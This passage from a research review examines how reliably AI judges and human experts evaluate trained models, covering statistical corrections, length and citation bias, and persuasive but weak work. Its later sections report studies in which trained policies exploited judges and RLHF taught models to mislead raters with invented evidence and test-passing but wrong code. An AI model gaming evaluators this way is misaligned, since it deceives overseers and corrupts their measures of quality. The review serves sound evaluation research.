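The 100 expert ratings alone would have given 58%, with a margin of error of about 9.7 points. If the experts and the judge disagreed on only 20 pairs, all in the same direction, the margin for the corrected estimate is about 8.0 points. Getting the same precision from experts alone would take about 145 ratings. The improvement comes from the variance of the estimate, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*:

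variance = Var(judge) ÷ N + Var(expert − judge) ÷ n.

With 2,000 pairs, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how much the difference between expert and judge ratings varies from pair to pair. If the judge had favoured the trained model in 24 pairs where the experts did not, and the experts had favoured it in 4 where the judge did not, the correction would still be −20 points, but the margin would be 9.8 points, slightly wider than without the judge. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it predicts the experts' ratings poorly.

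The correction is also the judge–expert gap with its sign reversed. The 2,000 extra pairs help estimate how often experts would prefer the trained model, but they add little information about the gap, which is estimated mainly from the 100 pairs that both the judge and the experts rated. The corrected win rate estimates what these experts would have said about all the pairs, so it includes any bias the experts have.

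With very few expert ratings, the correction itself becomes noisy. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address this by modelling the judge's mistakes directly. If a share θ of outputs are failures, the judge will flag

(share of failures it catches × θ) + (share of good outputs it wrongly flags × (1 − θ)).

Shen and colleagues estimate all three unknowns together and restrict the two error rates to ranges that are plausible given the expert ratings. This can introduce a small bias but makes the estimate less noisy. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when expert ratings were scarcest.

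Developers may also be tempted to use the first expert ratings to decide what to rate next, but the simple formula above doesn't allow this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier verdicts. Newer methods drop this assumption.

### How much an AI judge can save

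Adding more judge scores reduces the need for expert ratings only up to a point. Kim shows that the minimum number is

n* × (1 − ρ²),

where n* is the number of expert ratings needed without the judge and ρ² is the share of the variation in expert ratings that the judge's scores explain. If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, 2,000 judge scores reduce the requirement to 65 expert ratings, and no number of judge scores can reduce it below 60.

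Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot be this high when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Their main result applies when each output is either good or bad, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, the sample is random and the correction method is unbiased. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are truly good, and A the share of outputs on which the judge is right. If

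0.5 ≤ A ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can at best double the value of each expert rating, so it saves no more than half of them.

For example, suppose 90 of a model's 100 outputs are good and the judge is right about 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 bad outputs and its 10 mistakes are good outputs that it rejected, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so each expert rating is worth about 1.8 ratings.

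High agreement can also be worthless. If experts passed 90% of outputs, a judge that passed 90% at random would agree with them 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). It would have no average bias, but its verdicts would be unrelated to which outputs were bad, so using it would not reduce the number of expert ratings needed.

In a comparison between two models, b is the win rate, so the condition often fails. If the true win rate is 60% and the judge is right about 80% of pairs, A is greater than b and the judge could in principle save more than half of the ratings. In practice the savings have usually been smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the greatest possible gain from using GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot answers. For some models, the gain came close to doubling the value of the expert ratings, but it never fully doubled it.

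GDPval's automated grader would save much less. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. If wins and losses were about equally common, ρ would be roughly 2 × 0.657 − 1 = 0.31 and ρ² about 0.10. The number of comparisons would fall only from 207 to about 187, and their cost at $86 an hour from $17,802 to about $16,100.

Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, each expert rating could be worth up to four ratings used without the judge. A judge might be that accurate when it has a reference answer or can check a claim by running a program, but this is less likely for an essay or a research plan.

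Developers can also manage with somewhat fewer expert ratings if they concentrate them where the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge explains 80% of the variation in expert ratings for one group of 500 outputs and 30% for another. To match the precision of 200 expert ratings, the best plan uses 33 ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. An even split would need about 102, and a plan that concentrates on the group where the judge is more reliable would need 195. In the cases Kim tested, the best plan needed at most 12.9% fewer ratings than sampling both groups at the same rate.

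Exploitation tends to reduce these savings. If a policy gets the judge's top score on most of its outputs, as some of Liu and colleagues' policies did, the score can't predict which outputs experts will like. The developer then needs almost as many expert ratings as without the judge, although this is when an expert check is most valuable.

### Why old ratings cannot be reused

Once a developer has used expert ratings to tune a judge, those ratings are no longer held out, and even light tuning can inflate the judge's agreement with them. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for a judge and tests each on the same 100 expert verdicts. If every prompt truly agrees with experts 70% of the time and the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 79% by luck. The errors probably overlap, which shrinks the effect, but the best prompt's score will still be too high on average.

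This also biases prediction-powered inference. A judge tuned on a set of ratings will match those experts unusually well on those outputs, so the average difference between its ratings and theirs will be too small, and the correction will leave some of the judge's bias in place. Developers should set aside the audit ratings before tuning. After an audit, they can use its ratings to improve the next judge, but they need new ones for the next audit.

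Even ratings that nobody has used for tuning become outdated when the policy changes. Suppose that before training, 30% of a policy's outputs are failures. The judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs, so it flags 31% overall. A developer who knows these error rates can recover the true failure rate:

(0.31 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 30%.

Now suppose the policy learns a trick that hides half of the failures the judge used to catch, while the true failure rate stays at 30%. The judge flags only 19% of outputs, and the old correction gives

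(0.19 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 13%.

The developer would conclude that training had cut failures by more than half, although nothing had improved. The calculation is right, but it uses error rates from the model before training. For this reason, Shen and colleagues' method requires the expert-rated and judge-rated outputs to come from the same model. Dorner and colleagues likewise warn that a judge's bias can differ greatly between models, so researchers have to estimate it again for each one.

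Old ratings can still help plan the next check. Kim's formula requires an estimate of ρ², which usually comes from a pilot study. If the pilot used outputs from before training and the policy has since learned to exploit the judge, the estimate will probably be too high and the planned sample too small. A developer can guard against this by collecting a first batch of ratings on the new outputs, estimating ρ² again and using the new estimate to set the final sample size.

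## Whether experts also reward length and citations

Expert ratings can expose an AI judge's bias only if the experts have less of that bias. A bias toward length is the easiest to test, because researchers can add words to a text without adding anything useful and see whether its ratings rise. This bias also matters in practice, since the medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained came to write much longer answers.

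### A randomized trial of padding

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, ran this test on reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference that uses peer reviews to help decide which papers to accept. They selected ten papers, picked one review of each at random and wrote a longer version by hand. They repeated the heading of each text box as an opening sentence, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out the form's multiple-choice items and pasted in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words, but the substance stayed the same.

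The raters were 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers from the conference; meta-reviewers oversee the reviews of many papers. They worked on similar topics but had not handled the papers in the experiment. Each received one paper and one version of its review, and the researchers did not tell them the experiment was about length. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29.

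The raters also scored four specific qualities on five-point scales. The last column gives the chance that a rating of the padded version is higher than a rating of the original, with ties counted as half:

| Quality | Scale | Rise with padding | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage of required aspects | 5 points | 0.83 | 71% |
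| Constructive feedback | 5 points | 0.37 | 60% |
| Support for its claims | 5 points | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding of the paper | 5 points | 0.25 | 57% |

Randomization makes this result convincing. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study from a 2012 computer vision conference, where authors found longer reviews slightly more helpful. Those reviews may really have been more helpful, perhaps because careful reviewers write more. In the trial, both groups rated the same ten reviews, and chance decided who saw which version. Neither the original reviewers' care nor the raters' strictness can therefore explain the difference, except by luck. By reshuffling the raters between the two groups 20,000 times, the researchers estimated that the probability of luck producing such a large effect was below 1 in 10,000.

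Coverage ratings rose most, by about a fifth of the scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Raters seem to have inferred completeness partly from length. If experts checking an AI judge did the same, a policy that learned to pad its answers could appear more thorough to both. Ratings of how well the reviews supported their claims also rose, even though the researchers had added no evidence.

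The effect may differ in an ordinary expert check. The raters were unpaid volunteers whose scores had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision. People who had reviewed the same paper might have noticed the repetition sooner. Each rater also saw only one version, whereas experts in a pairwise comparison see a shorter alternative that might make the padding more obvious.

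More experienced raters are not clearly less susceptible to the effect, which was 0.39 points among meta-reviewers and 0.58 among reviewers. With only 124 meta-reviewers, the difference could easily be due to chance. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier comparisons of experienced and novice essay markers. In both, the experienced markers' scores followed essay length slightly more closely.

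Their own experiment shows how hard it is to tell who is biased. They gave 84 trainee teachers essays of different lengths that professional markers had scored equally. The trainees gave less credit for length than the professionals had, perhaps because they undervalued the effort of developing an argument in a foreign language. But if the professionals had rewarded length for its own sake, the longer essays would have been of lower quality than shorter ones with the same score, and the trainees would have been right to mark them down. Any bias in expert scores therefore affects a comparison that uses those scores to hold quality constant.

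### Longer answers that may also be better

Outside such experiments, longer answers often contain more useful information, so experts may have good reason to prefer them. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models*, Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026) asked five AI systems 26 questions about hip replacement. Three orthopaedic surgeons compared the 130 answers with a German clinical guideline and agreed on a score for each, without knowing which system had written it.

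Ratings rose steeply with length. Among answers to the same question, doubling the word count was associated with 16.2 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating and 33.5 times the odds of a higher comprehensiveness rating. For accuracy, this means that if an answer had a 50% chance of scoring above a certain level, one twice as long would have had about a 94% chance. After the researchers accounted for which system wrote each answer, the odds ratios fell to 10.3 for accuracy and 26.9 for comprehensiveness. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 26 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted accuracy estimate runs from 3.6 to 29.7.

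These answers were very short, with system averages of 32 to 78 words, compared with 28 words for the guideline's own recommendations. At that length, another 30 words can add a condition or a treatment that the shorter answer left out, and the system with the shortest answers tended to omit or simplify core recommendations. The surgeons may have rewarded this extra content rather than length itself.

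Alalman and colleagues also could not exclude a halo effect, in which raters impressed by an answer's length rate its other qualities higher. Length did not completely determine the ratings, since GPT-4 used 20% fewer words than GPT-4o but scored almost as well on accuracy (3.62 versus 3.69 out of 4). But the study did not include padded answers, so it can't separate the surgeons' preference for content from their preference for length.

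*Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that models that wrote longer answers tended to answer more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. It attributes this to the models' underlying ability rather than their wordiness, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with one of the shortest average answers. GPT-5.5 averaged about 990 words, compared with about 2,320 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 536 for the experts' reference answers. Much of the extra text in the models' answers consisted of headings, background and discussion of undisputed points.

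### How strongly AI judges prefer length

AI judges also strongly prefer longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models each answer the clinical questions in Real-POCQi and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, out of a maximum possible move of seven, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

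These figures have the same weakness as the surgeons' ratings, because the longer answers may have been better. Physician ratings of these answers were still incomplete when the paper appeared. In Feng and colleagues' earlier study of the same questions, every system's accuracy margin with physicians turned positive when its answer was the longer one. The surgeons' odds and the AI judges' ranks are on different scales, so comparing them cannot show which group is more biased.

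Direct tests show that some AI judges reward length for its own sake. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which long clinical answers still received high scores after researchers had matched them with unrelated questions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares each answer with a padded version and with a shortened version that leaves out content. A judge that rewards only length will choose the longer text in both tests, while one that recognizes quality will reject the shortened answer but not prefer the padded one.

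Three of the five judges in that study favoured the padded text, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. They also chose the complete answer over the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time, so they responded to content as well as length. Claude leaned slightly against padding, at −0.12, and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. An AI judge therefore does not necessarily reward padding, and a developer can test a judge for this bias before using it in training.

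### Researchers who vote on scientific answers

The best evidence that experts can avoid favoring longer answers comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It collected more than 20,000 votes on a platform where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote on two AI answers. The initial 102 researchers had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Both models in a comparison received the same 30 passages from the literature, and the platform removed bold text, bullet points and similar formatting.

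To measure the effect of length, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B).

The strengths are those of the AI models that wrote the answers, and γ measures how much length influences the vote. On SciArena, γ was 0.141, so if the two models are equally strong, an advantage of one unit on the length scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 53.5%. The equivalent coefficient was 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on general questions, and 0.33 on Search Arena, where they compare answers based on web searches. On the same scale, these coefficients would raise the chance to about 56% and 58%.

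Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, adding controls for the number, variety and age of the citations and for how much of each answer's content is missing from the other. With these controls, length had no significant effect on the researchers' votes. Hou and colleagues applied a similar analysis to ResearchQA, a dataset in which 31 annotators with PhD-level training judged scientific answers, and had four AI models judge the pairs in both datasets.

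The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its length advantage grows by one standard deviation:

| Judge | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 0.0 (not significant) | Not significant |

On SciArena, three of the AI judges favoured longer answers but the researchers did not, so expert votes could expose that bias. On ResearchQA, length mattered more to the experts than to any of the AI judges. Neither result alone is enough to conclude whether experts in general favour longer answers.

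The ResearchQA figure is much less reliable. It comes from 169 comparisons, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13.9 to 29.0 points. All the comparisons involve the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis does not control for which one wrote each answer. If the better model also tended to write more, some of its advantage would appear as an effect of length. The SciArena analysis covers 23 models and accounts for their overall strength. Hou and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the annotators, voting procedures and answers were different, but they did not test this.

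When Hou and colleagues told AI judges to ignore length, each judge made the same decision as before on at least 97% of the SciArena pairs.

### Citations as a sign of quality

A long list of references can also make an answer look thorough. On SciArena, the number of citations had little influence (a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena). Whether the citations supported the text mattered more. Zhao and colleagues used an AI model to classify them and found that supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it (−0.154). On Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped nearly as much as supporting ones.

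Hou and colleagues' reanalysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which they measure by entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Ten citations to ten different sources give a diversity of 3.32, while ten citations split evenly between two sources give a diversity of 1. On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by about 3.5 points. On ResearchQA, diversity raised the chance by 11.7 points and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5.

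Adding a new source usually raises both the number and the diversity of citations, and the two effects partly cancel out, so researchers don't necessarily dislike answers that cite more papers. The negative effect of number applies to answers with equal diversity and length, where extra citations are often repeated references to the same papers. This may also explain why the original analysis found a small positive effect and the reanalysis a negative one.

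The human experts were also better than the AI judges at penalizing broken references. In ResearchQA, the experts favoured answers less when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, with a drop of 10.1 points per standard deviation. None of the four AI judges showed a significant effect. The experts could open the cited sources, while the AI judges saw only the text.

*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite finding for citation counts. It describes ScienceArena, a separate platform where PhD students and faculty compare anonymous AI outputs. For literature reviews, the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" when the two outputs differed clearly. Reviews that discussed a few important papers in depth often lost to reviews with more references. The paper suggests that voters treated frequent citation markers as a sign of expertise.

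The paper gives no vote counts or coefficients for this claim, so its evidence is weaker than that of the SciArena analyses. Its main example is a literature review with only five citations, which voters could reasonably have rejected for poor coverage. The researchers also did not control for content, so the reviews with more citations may have covered more of the field. Still, the finding is plausible for literature reviews, because readers expect breadth and rarely have time to check every reference.

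### When experts seem to resist length

The type of text seems to matter. On the same ScienceArena platform, voters preferred short peer reviews that focused on a paper's main strengths and weaknesses. In one example, the losing review had 7,256 words and was more than four times as long as the winner. The padded reviews at NeurIPS averaged only 755 words, so they may have looked thorough without being tiresome. Experts might therefore reward moderate padding and punish extreme padding, and a policy could learn to stay within the rewarded range.

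Comparing two texts side by side may help raters avoid rewarding length, but it is not enough. The human raters in the Reddit experiment usually preferred a summary that someone had improved by shortening it. SciArena voters also saw both answers and were not noticeably swayed by length. The ResearchQA annotators saw both answers too, but they appeared to favour longer ones strongly. Their qualifications and access to sources did not remove the effect, although some of it may have come from differences between the two models.

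The question that experts answer could matter more. Padding at NeurIPS had its largest effect on coverage, and in the surgeons' ratings, length was more strongly associated with comprehensiveness than with accuracy. An expert judging whether a text is complete has to know what is missing, which takes more work than noticing how much is there. None of these studies varied the question, the type of text and the layout in one experiment, so these explanations are tentative.

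The weak effect of length on SciArena is consistent with the NeurIPS trial. The trial measured the effect of adding empty text, while SciArena measured natural differences between answers, where extra length could include useful details, tangents and repetition all at once. A preference for length could go unnoticed if voters also disliked the tangents, so researchers who show little of that preference on SciArena might still rate padded answers higher.

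### Separating length from quality

Padding trials give the clearest evidence because the researchers decide what to add, but the added text may not resemble what a policy learns to write. The NeurIPS padding repeated material already on the page, while a trained policy might add plausible background or unnecessary warnings. Experts could find such additions harder to recognize as padding, and some might be useful. Adding a shortened version, as *Judging the Judges* did for AI models, would show whether experts can also tell when real content is missing.

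Researchers can control for length without using artificial text by comparing only outputs of similar length. In another part of their study, Goldberg and colleagues examined whether authors favour reviews that recommend accepting their papers. They compared two reviews only if the longer was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter and other raters had scored them within one point of each other. In the resulting 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average.

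Matching works poorly when training has changed the length of almost every output. If a policy's answers are about three times as long as before, few pairs will fall within the 1.5 limit, and those that do will contain unusually short answers from the trained policy or unusually long ones from the untrained policy. Matching also leaves some difference in length, and it cannot show how experts would respond to the longer answers that users will receive.

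Regression keeps all the pairs and estimates the effect of length. Suppose experts prefer a trained model in 70% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.85, and its answers are one unit longer on average. Adjusting for length with SciArena's coefficient of 0.141 lowers the log-odds to 0.71 and the win rate to about 67%. Using Search Arena's coefficient of 0.33 instead lowers the win rate to about 63%. A developer therefore needs to estimate the coefficient from the experts in the check, because one from another group could give the wrong correction.

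Adjusting for length can remove real improvement even when the coefficient is right. If training taught a model to mention an important side effect, its answers would become both longer and better, and the adjustment would subtract some of that gain. Zhao and colleagues examined why o3 often won on SciArena and found that its strengths included more detailed discussion of the cited papers and broader coverage, both of which take space. A linear model can also miss a preference that rises up to a certain length and then falls. And if every trained answer is longer than every untrained one, the regression can barely separate the effect of length from the effect of training.

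*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by prompting models for answers of different lengths, so that differences in ability between models have less influence on the estimated effect of length. The benchmark uses the estimate to lower the scores of answers longer than a reference length and raise those of shorter ones. But a model's longer answers usually also contain more content, so such an estimate can still mix the effects of length and content.

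Researchers can also test whether the gap between the AI judge's scores and the experts' scores grows with answer length. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) does this for answers about software code and reports a correlation of 0.179 between answer length and the AI panel's score minus the human panel's score. The AI panel's scores therefore tended to rise slightly relative to the humans' as answers got longer, but length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap. This method would miss a preference for length that both panels shared equally, because the subtraction cancels it out.

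## Whether experts are taken in by convincing but weak work

Even a short text can impress readers by sounding confident, using technical terms, supplying specific details or making claims that would take hours to check. If a judge rewards these features, an expert check will expose the problem only if the experts aren't swayed by them too. Decades before language models existed, researchers were testing whether such features sway educated audiences. Newer studies compare experts' ratings with an answer key or with what happened when somebody carried out the work.

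### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor lecture as "Dr Fox" on mathematical game theory and its use in physician education, a subject he knew nothing about. According to Armstrong (1980), the lecture consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, and the organizers gave him an impressive but invented biography. The 55 listeners, across three sessions, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They had half an hour for discussion afterwards, but none of them realized that the lecture was nonsense, and they rated it as clear and stimulating.

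These listeners were highly educated, but not in game theory. Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* says the original hypothesis concerned experienced students in "a new learning situation". The experiment therefore shows how a confident speaker can affect professionals outside their own field, but it does not show that the speaker would have fooled a game theorist.

*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) repeated the experiment with the original video and several groups of students. The students also rated the lecture highly, but when asked directly, they did not believe they had learned anything. Walker notes that the 1973 questionnaire never asked whether listeners had understood the talk. Answers to a general question about quality can therefore reflect enjoyment, while a more specific question reveals doubts the same person already has.

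Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* includes the abstract of another follow-up, in which 207 students watched and rated lectures that varied in content and delivery. Their ratings reflected how much material a lecture covered when the delivery was dull, but not when it was entertaining. If expert raters responded the same way, their ratings could stay high while the content got worse, which would be a serious problem for a check on training.

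### Meaningless mathematics and irrelevant neuroscience

The NeurIPS padding trial added empty text to reviews. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, added a single sentence to an abstract. He recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research, and showed them the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a prison record affects job prospects. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Its symbols corresponded to nothing in the abstract. Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100:

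| Field of degree | Participants | Average lead of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Graduates in mathematics, science and technology gave no extra credit for the equation, although the 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points means a small effect can't be ruled out. There were too few medical graduates to tell whether they gave extra credit. Experience of reading research did not help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

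Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so the social scientists in the sample were probably closer to the subject than the mathematicians, but they still gave the equation credit. This seems to have depended on whether readers could evaluate the added sentence, though Eriksson did not test this explanation directly. By the same logic, a biologist rating a research plan may judge the biology well and still give credit for an impressive but unsuitable statistical model.

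A similar 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues used neuroscience. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and results. Participants read about a psychological finding, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. A good explanation gave a reason, such as that people have trouble imagining another point of view. A bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, but these details added nothing to the explanation.

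Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that bad explanations received from 81 novices, and even from 22 students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience. It did not raise the ratings from 48 neuroscience experts, who rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, 84 of whom had a PhD or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. The neuroscience again impressed people less as their expertise increased. But on a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged only 0.89 and empty ones 0.20. The researchers found no reliable sign that experts separated the two better than other participants did, and some experienced academics gave 2 or 3 points to statements that explained nothing. The evidence is mixed, because experts did much better in an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, where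 they gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

Technical vocabulary is probably a modest danger overall. Väth and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 experiments that found that neuroscience had only a mild effect on laypeople. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations* (2025) tested whether people favour explanations with irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, and did not find the effect in three preregistered experiments. A greater worry for checking AI outputs is that some experts accepted empty explanations even without jargon, because a language model can easily write a fluent paragraph that restates a question as if it were an answer.

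### Research ideas before and after testing

Research proposals are particularly hard to judge because the results that would test them do not exist yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well experts' ratings of proposals held up once other researchers had carried them out. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The reviewers rated the AI ideas higher, without knowing who had written which.

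For the new study, 43 researchers named their preferred topics, and each received a random idea on one of them. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24, but the researchers did not know the source of theirs. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), but not the proposed method. On average they spent 103 hours on the work. A new group of 58 expert reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. They wrote 181 reviews, averaging 52.5 minutes on each.

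The scores run from 1 to 10. For effectiveness, the first group of reviewers rated how well they expected the idea to work, and the second group rated how well it had worked.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
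| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each of the four measures, while human ideas barely changed except in overall score. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant on every measure. AI ideas also ended up below human ones on all four, but when each idea's scores were averaged into one, these final differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that human ideas were better in the end.

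A stricter second group of reviewers cannot explain the result by itself, because it would have lowered both sets of scores. The overall score of human ideas fell by 0.63 points, perhaps for this reason, but the score of AI ideas fell by 1.35 points more. There is also little sign in the reviewers' ratings that AI ideas were executed worse, although the people who carried them out spent about 19 fewer hours on them. The reviewers thought that both groups had followed the original ideas about equally closely (6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones), and they gave the code the same average score.

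Ordinary rating noise is also an unlikely cause. The researchers grouped the ideas by author and assigned them at random, rather than selecting ideas with high first scores, so ratings that were too high or too low by chance should roughly balance in each group.

### What the first reviewers could have known

The study tests the experts as well as the ideas because the experts' ratings of expected effectiveness were predictions. Reviewers expected AI ideas to score 1.17 points higher than human ones, but after the experiments the AI ideas scored 0.66 points lower. Across individual ideas, the first scores were mostly poor predictors of the later ones, and for excitement about AI ideas the relationship was moderately negative.

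These reviewers may, however, have correctly judged how promising the ideas were, because a sensible method can fail for reasons that only appear when somebody runs it. One reviewer wrote that an idea's prospects were "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. Others scored ideas on the assumption that the method would work.

Unpredictable results alone would not favour either source, though, because they would make some human and some AI ideas do worse than expected and others do better. The AI ideas did worse on average, so they must have differed in some way that the reviewers did not take into account. That difference may not have been visible in the written ideas. A model can describe a method as convincingly as an experienced researcher can, but it lacks the experience that leads a researcher to drop an unworkable method before writing it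 down.

The novelty scores are harder to reconcile with this defence. Running an experiment does not change whether an idea is new, yet the novelty score of AI ideas fell by about a point. The first reviewers may have mistaken unfamiliar wording for a new idea, or the second group may have let disappointing results lower their opinion of everything else. The second explanation is less convincing as an account of why AI ideas led in novelty before there were any results.

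Reviewers also overlooked problems they could have looked for in the proposals. After the experiments, they criticized missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and methods that would not generalize, but comments on the proposals had rarely mentioned these. Some AI proposals were attractive because they promised more than anyone was likely to deliver. One planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced those people with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed the lack of human ratings as a weakness. Researchers dropped planned human ratings in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving out all six did not change the main result, so unrealistic promises of this kind explain only a small part of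 it.

A smaller study found a similar problem. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In ten pairs, a judge given only the final text rated the untested version higher, and access to a literature search did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but an idea that has survived experiments has at least some evidence behind it.

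The ratings measure how promising a proposal looks, whether readers were fooled into missing visible faults or careful reading could not have revealed the faults. Which explanation is right therefore matters little to a developer who wants to know whether the ratings measure real improvement. This applies to the research plans in Goel and colleagues' study, which experts compared but nobody carried out. Both plans in each pair came from an AI model, so a general tendency to overrate AI proposals might have cancelled out, but not if training made the plans more persuasive.

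### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed training having this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared two small language models of about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human approval. They chose tasks with known answers so they could tell when a rater had accepted a wrong one.

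In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

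Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two different judges. One had learned from public votes on Chatbot Arena and the other from people's ratings of similar answers and arguments. The reward for programs was simply whether they passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose in all three cases:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
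|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models had barely become more accurate, but raters' overall error rate on the second reading model rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The raters were not careless. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

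Before training, the reading model often argued for one answer and then defended the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The programs written after training were harder to read, so raters relied more on running simple tests. Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests, even though the raters had written the tests and the model had never seen them.

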